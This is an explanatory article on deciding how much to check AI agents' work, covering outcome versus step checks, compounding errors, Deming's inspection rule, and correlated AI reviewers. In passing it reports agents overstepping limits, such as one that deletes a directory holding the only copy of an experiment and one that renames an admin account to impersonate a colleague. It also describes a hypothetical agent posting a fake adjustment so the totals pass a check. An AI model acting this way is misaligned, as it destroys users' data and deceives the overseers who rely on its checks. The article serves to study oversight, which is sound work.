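# How Much to Check AI-Produced Work: Outcomes, Intermediate Steps, Risk and Delayed Feedback

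## What it means to check an outcome or check the steps

Anyone who receives work from an AI system can test the finished result, review the steps that produced it, or accept it unchecked. Checking takes time and money, but so does dealing with errors that get through. Software testers and reliability engineers faced this trade-off long before it applied to AI systems. It has become more pressing because many AI systems now work as agents. In these systems, a language model chooses an action, such as a command or a mouse click, reads the result, and chooses the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps with nobody watching.

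### Two places to look

An outcome check tests the finished result regardless of how it was produced, such as by comparing the total in a new spreadsheet with the total on the original invoices. A step check examines the intermediate actions, reasoning or code that led to the result, for example by reading the agent's log to see which invoices it opened and what it typed. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction between outcome verification, which evaluates what a system produced, and process verification, which evaluates how the system produced it.

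Checking the outcome and checking the steps can give different results. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) grade every run of a web-browsing agent twice. The process grade, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task. The outcome grade is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent sent to buy a product finds the right one but is stopped by a login wall, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome because it didn't make the purchase.

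It is more worrying when a run passes the outcome check but does harm along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one of them, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. A test of the finished project could not reveal this. Someone reading the log would have seen the deletion, but could have prevented it only by reading while the agent worked.

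### Oracles, errors and delay

Checking an outcome or the steps requires some way to tell whether the work is right. Software testers call this an oracle, which can be a known answer, a test suite, a proof checker or a person who knows the field. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of checking an outcome with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, the tester has to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400 to judge that answer. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers often use partial oracles instead, which can expose some wrong answers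 without anyone knowing the right one. For example, they might run two independent programs on the same input and treat any disagreement as a possible bug.

Language models now act as oracles too, by writing tests or judging output directly. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such systems and found that just over half reached their verdicts without a written specification of what the program should do. Some used the existing code as the standard, which catches later changes but misses any bug already there. Others relied on what the model had learned in training. Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one could cite to support a verdict if someone challenged it.

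The **error rate** is the share of outputs or steps that are wrong before checking. An agent that mistypes five invoices in every hundred has an error rate of 5%.

The **detection rate** is the share of wrong outputs that a check catches. A reviewer who finds three of those five invoices has a detection rate of 60%. The rate depends heavily on what the checker knows. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, gave a second model the opening steps of coding-agent runs and asked whether each run was already unrecoverable. The model flagged 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when it had only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. On runs where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, having the requirements raised the model's detection rate from 3% to 22%.

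A **false pass** is a wrong output that a check accepts. If an agent enters one invoice $100 too high and another $100 too low, the totals still match, so a check that compares only the totals will accept the work. Papers use opposite terms for this error. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failed test reported as passed, whereas Rosset and colleagues use "false positive" for a failed run judged a success. On their measure, two earlier automatic checkers for web agents had false-pass rates of at least 45% and 22%, against 1% to 8% for their own. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so a sound oracle gives no false passes, though it may still reject good work.

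A **silent error** gives no sign when it happens, and only a later check or its consequences reveal it. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent whose command to enter a code repository failed without a message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. It discovered the mistake 21 steps later, at step 23, when another command reported that it was not in a repository. Rahman and colleagues, using labels that marked each step as right or wrong, found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

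**Feedback delay** is the time between an error being made and someone learning of it. For a bad loan, it may be months. Machine-learning researchers use a similar measure, verification latency, which *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines as the time between a case arriving and its true answer arriving. The delay is infinite if no answer ever comes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives fraud and forecasts as examples of delay, since a bank confirms fraud only after a dispute is resolved and nobody can score a forecast until its date has passed. Delay also occurs within a single task. Across the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Those runs used models from 2025, so the step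 numbers may not hold for current models.

### How errors compound over a long task

Suppose a task has *N* steps, each of which needs the ones before it to be right. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability *p*^*N*. At 90% accuracy per step, ten steps all succeed 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 16 steps | 100 steps |
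|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 19% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 85% | 37% |

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the chance that it has made no errors falls below one half at step 69. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses this arithmetic to argue that people will have to keep checking long tasks at intervals even as agents improve.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, and measurements contradict both assumptions. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, in which agents had to make requests to simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time, which predicts success on about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which counts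 only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so some errors don't affect the result. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a simulated world tends to handle the later part.

Rahman and colleagues measured how strongly errors cluster. After a correct step, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%.

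This clustering makes the average error rate a poor input to the formula. If each step in the computer-use figures depends only on the one before, about 11% of steps will be wrong over a long run. Using that rate, only about 15% of 16-step runs would be clean (0.89^16). But every step in a clean run follows a correct one, so the relevant error rate is the 5.3% rate after a correct step, which gives 42%. The share is higher because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

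It also matters whether an agent repairs its errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, borrow a distinction from dependable computing between an error, which is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure, in which the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. An error that the agent fixes in time never becomes a failure. Of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 71% had recovered from at least one error. How often agents recover depends on their environment. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software-engineering agents often overlooked their own mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback to work from and solved only 19%.

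So *p*^*N* is the chance that a run contains no errors, and the chance of a good result can be much higher. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It predicts that long runs will either go well or derail badly, with no reliable way yet to tell in advance which will happen.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had eight participants oversee agents on everyday and office tasks. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when one early mistake could mean redoing everything. Checking every step also had little appeal, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

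### Three invented jobs

The three jobs below and all their numbers are invented. The jobs differ mainly in how soon and how clearly anyone can tell that the work is wrong.

**Job 1 (invented)** is an agent moving a firm's invoice records to a new accounting system in 16 dependent steps. If the earlier steps went right, each step goes wrong 5% of the time, which is close to the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured after a correct step. As the table above shows, 44% of such migrations contain no error and 56% contain at least one. The firm has a good oracle because the totals in the two systems should match, and a clerk can reconcile them as soon as the agent finishes. An error that changes a total has almost no feedback delay. An invoice filed under the wrong supplier changes no overall total, so the reconciliation would give it a false pass.

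**Job 2 (invented)** is 200 AI-written code changes a month to a payment service. Of these, 2% have a serious fault, or four a month on average. A review costs $50 per change and counts as a step check, since the reviewer reads the code. A missed fault costs $5,000, and faults surface after 30 days on average. The changes do not depend on one another, but with 200 a month, the chance of a month with no faulty change is 0.98^200, or under 2%. If nobody reviews anything, about four undiscovered faults are live in the service at any moment.

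**Job 3 (invented)** is a market report with 60 factual claims, two of them false. A firm uses it to make a decision whose result it will know after 18 months. The claims are the steps here, and someone can look each of them up today. The outcome is how the decision turns out. Even once known, it is a poor test of the report, because unrelated factors can make a decision go badly despite sound facts or well despite false ones. A light check of the steps can also miss the errors. A reader who picks ten claims at random and judges each correctly has about a 31% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

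Liang treats verifiability, the degree to which a machine can check that an output is correct, as separate from how novel the work is. Job 1 has high verifiability, Job 3 has low verifiability, and Job 2 falls somewhere between, depending on how much of the payment service its tests cover.

### The four quantities, and reversibility

How much to check depends on the error rate, the cost of checking, the cost of a miss and the feedback delay. A check saves more than it costs when the error rate is above a break-even rate, which depends on the two costs and the check's detection rate. Delay matters because work continues in the meantime. In Job 2, another 200 changes enter the service in the 30 days before a typical fault appears.

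The harm from a missed error depends on whether anyone can undo it. While the firm in Job 1 keeps its old system running, a bad migration takes little more than a second attempt to fix. Once the firm has paid suppliers from the new records, it has to recover money from other companies to correct the same mistake. Engineers in Job 2 can withdraw a faulty change quickly, but that does not return the payments it has already sent.

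Agents can make changes of this kind without anyone intending them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name, because the name was part of a system shared with other people. In Rahman and colleagues' audit of unsafe actions, 75% of the 65 cases were irreversible.

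Delay can also make a reversible error permanent. The firm in Job 3 can drop its plan at almost no cost on the day the report arrives, but after 18 months it may have signed leases and hired staff based on two false claims.

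## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

The firm in Job 2 (invented) could review all 200 of its monthly code changes, some of them, or none. Factories face the same choice with the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule, from his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, is to inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above a break-even rate, and none otherwise.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

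SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule. The analysis covers one kind of part. The factory tests each finished product before it leaves. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part always lets it pass. The factory has spare parts to replace defective ones.

Let *p* be the share of defective parts and *c* the cost of inspecting one part. Let *L* be the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that contains a bad part, and *r* the cost of finding a replacement part. On average, inspecting a part costs *c* + *pr*, and skipping the inspection costs *p*(*L* + *r*). The factory has to replace bad parts either way, so *r* cancels, and inspection saves *pL* − *c* per part. Inspection therefore saves money when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*, the break-even rate.

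Inspecting a sample of parts cannot be cheaper than both inspecting every part and inspecting none. If the factory inspects a fraction *f* of its parts, the average cost per part is *p*(*L* + *r*) − *f*(*pL* − *c*), which changes linearly with *f*. Inspecting half the parts therefore brings half the saving or loss of inspecting every part.

Deming described a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit would have saved money only if more than 1% of them were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, so testing lost almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, which made the break-even error rate 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was the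 cheapest policy.

The rule also requires a stable process, in which the share of defects varies only by chance around a steady average. SPC for Excel therefore warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process has not changed. Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection technology at a manufacturer, compared the rule with several real cases in 1985. Practice matched the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that firms would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely.

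Few AI jobs have a final test that catches every fault. In Job 2, a missed fault reaches customers, and its cost is harder to estimate than the cost of a repair. Michel Baudin, in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of a miss and is hard to quantify. The firm can instead use the formula to find the break-even cost of a missed fault. At a 2% fault rate and $50 a review, a perfect review is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than $2,500, so the firm only has to judge whether the cost is above or below that figure.

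### Checks that miss errors

If a check catches only a share *d* of the errors, it saves *pdL* − *c*, and the break-even error rate rises to *c*/(*dL*). The table applies this to Job 2, an invented example with a 2% fault rate, where each review costs $50 and each missed fault costs $5,000.

| Detection rate | Break-even error rate | Gain or loss per change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | +$50 |
| 80% | 1.25% | +$30 |
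| 60% | 1.67% | +$10 |
| 50% | 2% | $0 |
| 40% | 2.5% | −$10 |

Review saves the firm a net $2,000 a month if it catches 60% of faults and loses it $2,000 a month if it catches 40%. The firm therefore needs to know its reviewers' detection rate about as well as it knows its fault rate. The cost is still linear in the number of changes reviewed, so the cheapest choice is still to review either every change or none.

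Checks also reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models reviewing code often report errors in correct programs, and that more detailed prompts can make this more frequent. If the Job 2 review catches 60% of faults but also rejects 5% of sound changes, false alarms affect 4.9% of all changes. If each false alarm costs more than about $200 in engineers' time, they outweigh the review's $10 gain per change.

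The other jobs are further from the break-even point. In Job 1 (invented), 56% of migrations contain an error. A reconciliation that catches 60% of the bad migrations is worthwhile if it costs less than a third of what a bad migration costs. In Job 3 (invented), two of the 60 claims are false, so looking up every claim is worthwhile if a lookup costs less than a thirtieth of the harm from one false claim.

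### When it pays to check only some of the work

The all-or-none rule applies well beyond Deming's factory if two conditions are met. Items must be like independent draws from the same source, so that checking one gives no information about the next, and the total cost must be the sum of a separate cost for each item. The expected costs of checking and of not checking are then the same for every item, whatever earlier checks found, so the same choice is always best. This result covers elaborate sampling plans as well as simple ones, and it covers checks that make mistakes if those mistakes are also independent. AI work often breaks both conditions.

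In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues measured an error rate of about 3% after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. If checking a step is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%, then at these rates it is worthwhile only after a wrong step. A reader who finds one mistake in an agent's log should therefore keep reading.

**An unknown error rate.** Suppose the 2% fault rate in Job 2 averages two kinds of month (the figures are invented). In four months out of five the rate is 0.5%, and in the fifth it is 8%, perhaps because the agent is working on an unfamiliar part of the service. A review that catches 60% of faults loses an average of $35 per change in a low-rate month and gains $190 in a high-rate one. The firm can't tell in advance which kind of month it will be, but it can review the first 40 changes and continue only if it finds a fault.

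| Policy | Quiet month | Bad month | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review all 200 | −$7,000 | +$38,000 | +$2,000 |
| Review 40, continue if a fault appears | −$2,030 | +$33,750 | +$5,120 |

The sample earns more than twice as much as full review because it usually distinguishes bad months from quiet ones. The first 40 reviews find a fault in 86% of bad months and 11% of quiet ones.

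**Changing error rates.** Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has delivered one million parts, in lots of 1,000, with three defects. Sampling does little to keep bad parts out in this case, since inspecting 260 parts from a lot raises the chance that the rest are all good only from 99.6% to 99.7%. But a single defect is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and Baudin advises inspecting everything until it recovers. A firm that uses AI has more reason to expect such changes, since a new model version, an edited prompt or a new type of task can suddenly change the error rate. The firm can detect these changes by always checking a small sample of the work.

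Suppose the firm in Job 3 would send the whole report back if it found a single false claim, so finding the second would add nothing. Checking 30 of the 60 claims gives a 75% chance of finding at least one of the two false ones, and so three-quarters of the benefit of checking them all. If catching the bad report is worth 100 times the cost of one lookup, and the firm fixes the number of lookups in advance, the best number is 42.

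### When the person checking does not bear the loss

Deming's formula assumes that one party bears the cost of both the checks and the missed faults. In most workplaces, an employee does the checking and the employer bears most of the loss. If a missed fault in Job 2 costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1,000 rather than $5,000, a $50 review that catches 60% of faults is worth the reviewer's effort only when the fault rate is above 8.3%. At a 2% fault rate, skipping the review is rational for the reviewer but costs the firm money.

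*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem. A worker decides how often to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the result. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. A delegated task therefore succeeds with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *w*, where *a* is the AI system's success rate, *w* is the worker's own, and φ(*s*) is the share of AI errors that effort *s* reveals. The worker values success and dislikes failure and effort. The employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, but bears only part of the effort.

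Checking effort has diminishing returns in the model because workers catch the obvious errors first. In Huang and colleagues' illustrations, a worker who would catch half of all AI errors at full effort catches 20% of them with the first quarter of that effort and only 7% with the last quarter. The best amount of checking is therefore often between none and full effort. The worker's payoff, however, changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, as Deming's cost does with the share of parts inspected, so the worker delegates every task or none.

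Their illustrative numbers show how the worker's and employer's interests can diverge. The AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The employer also bears 30% of the worker's effort. In the table, doing the task by hand takes the worker 2 units of effort and a full check takes 1.

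| Worker's choice | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, if good at checking | 76% | 3.6 | 7.5 |

A worker who would catch half of AI errors at full effort chooses to check, and both the worker and the employer gain. A worker who would catch only a sixth delegates without checking. That worker saves 2 units of effort and loses 1.4 from a ten-point drop in success. The employer loses 2.6 from the same drop and saves only 0.6. The worker can make this choice without any bias or false belief about the AI system.

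Small changes in skill can also cause sudden changes in behaviour, so a little training in checking can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the task takes a faster worker only 1 unit of effort. If this worker would catch fewer than about 41% of AI errors at full effort, doing everything by hand is best. Just above 41%, the worker delegates everything and checks with three-quarters of full effort. The employer's value falls from 7.2 to 7.0 at the switch and does not recover until the catch rate passes about 44%.

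A better AI system can also leave the employer worse off. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a fast worker who is poor at checking switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, and the employer's value drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Huang and colleagues found that paying for checking effort reduces the range of cases in which delegation harms the employer, but only if the employer can observe that effort, for example in workflow records. If workers overestimate the AI system, delegation by more of them harms the employer.

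These results come from a model with chosen parameters. Huang and colleagues fit it to one set of real data, from a clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases, which illustrates how to estimate the parameters but does not test the theory. The clinician got 44.7% of cases fully right alone and 39.5% with AI help, which cut the time by about a third. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI system's errors.

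### What a second check adds

A second check can catch some of what the first one missed. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the effect of repeated checks when an agent keeps trying until one attempt passes all of them. The formula uses odds, the chance that an output is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. If the error rate is *p*, and each check passes a share *m* of wrong work and rejects a share *r* of right work, then after *t* checks

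odds that accepted work is wrong = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*m*/(1 − *r*))^*t*.

Wrong work passes a check with probability *m* and right work with probability 1 − *r*, so each pass multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by *m*/(1 − *r*). If wrong work passes as often as right work, this ratio is 1 and repeating the check doesn't help.

Take 10,000 outputs with a 2% error rate, and a check that passes 40% of wrong work and rejects 5% of right work.

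| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Accepted by one check | 80 | 9,310 | 0.85% |
| Accepted by two checks | 32 | 8,845 | 0.36% |

The second check catches 48 more errors and rejects 465 more good outputs, which the agent then has to produce again.

Deming's question applies again to a second review, with 0.85% as the new error rate. In Job 2, an invented example, the break-even rate for a review that catches 60% of faults is 1.67%, so a second $50 review would lose about $24 per change. It would pay if it cost less than $26, as an automated review might, or if a missed fault cost more than about $9,800.

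Repeated checks are worth more in a long chain, where one wrong step spoils the result. In Job 1 (invented), 44% of migrations are free of errors when nobody checks the steps. Requiring every step to pass one check of this quality raises that to 70%, and requiring two checks raises it to 86%. Long tasks can also be checked less often than at every step, and a later section covers the best interval between checks.

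The formula assumes that the checks are independent once we know whether the work is right or wrong. This assumption can fail even if the two checkers have nothing in common. Suppose half of the 200 errors are easy, so that any check catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that any check catches 30%. The average detection rate is still 60%, and the first check misses 80 errors, as before. But 70 of those are hard, so the second check catches only 30 and leaves 50, for an error rate of 0.56% instead of 0.36%.

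Errors tend to concentrate in the hard parts of a task. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic chains, its average error rate was 4.9% per step, but the rate varied too much between points in the chains for a single independent error rate to describe the data.

### Do separate checkers make separate mistakes?

Software engineers tested independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works as well as promised only if the versions fail independently.

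Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on one million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

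The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. The shared faults occurred across both universities, and Knight and Leveson attributed them to difficult parts of the problem and common misconceptions rather than to flaws in the specification.

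Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and said it did not show that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.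 Switching language or agent did not eliminate these shared failures.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and a vote easily removes a mistake that only one member makes. Voting left the shared error almost intact. The groups of three that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, and on 419 at most.

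Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

### AI reviewers and the author's blind spots

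The second check on AI work today usually comes from an AI model, often the same one that did the work. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, when judging solutions to programming problems, was more likely to mark its own as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and when they are more accurate.

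Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how this overlap affects a panel of AI judges that choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

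Some of that overlap could come from mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate judges would all look wrong on the same mislabelled example. The judges' accuracy also matters, not just their independence. On one benchmark, adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the three strong judges alone still reached a better majority verdict, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper and faster kind of AI grader.

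*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to the decision in Job 2. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had several models review them. One review by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 of the errors. Adding a second fresh review by Opus 4.6 brought the total to 64, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85. If the two models had missed errors independently of each other, they would have found about 96 between them.

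The decision to add a second check should depend on its detection rate for errors the first check missed. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors, but only 31% of the 94 that the first review had missed. If a second reviewer's detection rate in Job 2 (invented) fell in the same proportion, from 60% to 43%, the second review would be worth about $18 per change instead of $26.

Song's evidence has limits. An automatic matcher counted the errors found, with no manual audit, and the quoted pair of reviews was among the best Song compared. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. The lighter models Song tried did no better than the author model. Asking the author model for a second review in the same session did worse than one fresh review.

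To measure what a second check would add, a firm can take a sample of its own outputs that passed the first check, have a trusted expert find the remaining errors, and count how many of those the second check also finds. If it finds almost none, the money is better spent on a different kind of check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for checking code against a specification with tools that give a definite answer, because AI-written tests tend to reproduce the error patterns of the model that wrote them. A test based on a human-written requirement, or a total that has to match a bank statement, does not depend on the assumptions behind the model's work.

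## When checking the outcome is enough

A total that has to match a bank statement is quick to compare, and the person comparing it doesn't need to read anything the agent did. A firm can rely on an outcome check of this kind and leave the steps unread when five conditions hold:

- The oracle costs little to use compared with doing the work again.
- It covers everything the firm cares about.
- Its verdict arrives before an error does harm.
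- The firm can undo the work if the verdict is bad.
- The agent had no way to pass the check without doing the job.

### What reconciled totals miss

Job 1 (invented), the migration of a firm's accounting records, easily meets the condition on checking effort. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a data-processing program can take as long as writing one. But a clerk can compare totals in minutes, because this tests only one consequence of a correct migration.

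Job 1 also meets the conditions on timing and reversal, provided the clerk reconciles the totals before the firm retires the old system or uses the new one to pay anyone. The weak point is coverage, because errors that cancel out and misfiled entries don't change the overall total. Suppose the records also include customer payments, and the agent records one customer's $800 payment in another customer's account. The customer who paid gets a reminder and perhaps a late fee, and the firm stops chasing the $800 that the other customer still owes. The table lists some possible errors and the checks that would find them.

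| Error in the new records (invented) | Overall total | Total per account | Comparison of every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice left out | Found | Found | Found |
| Two errors that cancel, in different accounts | Missed | Found | Found |
| A payment posted to the wrong customer | Missed | Found | Found |
| Two errors that cancel, in the same account | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A wrong due date | Missed | Missed | Found |
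| An invoice that was already wrong in the old system | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These gaps matter a lot when the agent often makes mistakes. In Job 1, 56% of migrations contain an error. If checking the overall total catches 60% of the bad ones, then out of 100 migrations, 44 clean ones and about 22 bad ones pass, so about a third of those that pass contain an error. Raising the detection rate to 90% with account totals cuts that share to 11%, and raising it to 99% with a full comparison cuts it to about 1%. If the agent got only 2% of migrations wrong, checking the overall total alone would leave an error in fewer than 1% of those that passed.

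A script that compares every field takes some effort to write but almost none to run. Wei recommends this kind of preparation, since an answer key or a thorough test suite can make a slow check fast. Someone other than the agent should write the script, because an agent that misread the old system's date format would probably misread it again.

The comparison also has to include things that should not have changed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the agent that deleted weeks of experimental data passed its test because the test made no such comparison. In Job 1, comparing suppliers' bank details and user permissions before and after the migration would reveal changes that nobody asked for. This is still an outcome check, but it defines the outcome more broadly.

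Job 1 can also fail the last condition. Suppose the totals differ by $312.40 and the agent posts an entry for that amount labelled "migration adjustment". The totals now match, but the records are no more accurate. Accountants make legitimate entries like this, so it may not look suspicious. The firm can prevent it by refusing any entry without a source document, or by hiding some of the checks from the agent.

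The other invented jobs miss more of the conditions. Job 2 falls short on coverage and reversal, and Job 3 falls short on timing because the verdict takes 18 months.

### Proof checkers

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms, however long or strange the proof is.

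Lean checks every line, but this still counts as an outcome check because the proof is the finished product. How the model found the proof and how many attempts failed first don't matter. Rechecking takes little compute, a wrong proof does no harm while it waits to be checked, and Lean won't accept a plausible but faulty argument unless its kernel has a bug.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. A 2026 result shows what this involves. It concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with probability *p*, independently of the others. Below a threshold *p*_c, every cluster of points joined by open links is finite, and above it there is an infinite cluster. A long-standing conjecture held that there is no infinite cluster at exactly *p*_c, in any dimension from two upwards. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues,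 2026) lists this among the important open problems that AI agents have recently solved, and cites a guide to the Lean version of the proof.

In symbols, the theorem is θ(*p*_c) = 0, where θ(*p*) is the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster. If the definitions accidentally described a finite grid, no cluster could be infinite and θ would be 0 for every *p*. Lean would accept the theorem, which would be true but worthless. A reader can guard against this by proving familiar facts from the same definitions. For example, θ(1) should equal 1, because every point belongs to an infinite cluster when all the links are open, but that proof would fail for a finite grid.

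The reader should also check which dimensions the statement covers, since mathematicians already had proofs for two dimensions and for eleven or more. Lean lets a writer leave a gap in a proof or add an assumption as an axiom, but it flags the gaps and can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so checking for these is quick.

The inspection is much shorter than reading the whole proof, but it does take expertise. Liang suggests that for AI work in general, criteria a machine can check may reduce the effort of checking to a fixed amount, whatever the length of the task. The effort of saying what one wants still grows with the part of the task that is new to the agent.

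Without a complete formal proof, checking can take longer than discovery. AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by repeatedly adjusting the weights on the training examples. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, used GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to show that the weights don't always settle into a repeating cycle, which had been an open question since 2012. Finding the counterexample took about two weeks, and verifying it took more than a month. Computer algebra with exact arithmetic certified all the finite calculations, but people had to check the argument that connected them.

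Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that machine checking will spread from proofs and code to ordinary documents, which will carry a checklist showing which AI models judged them accurate and consistent. Such a checklist would be useful, but the models would miss some of the same errors, and it would have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which checks proofs mechanically.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended ones

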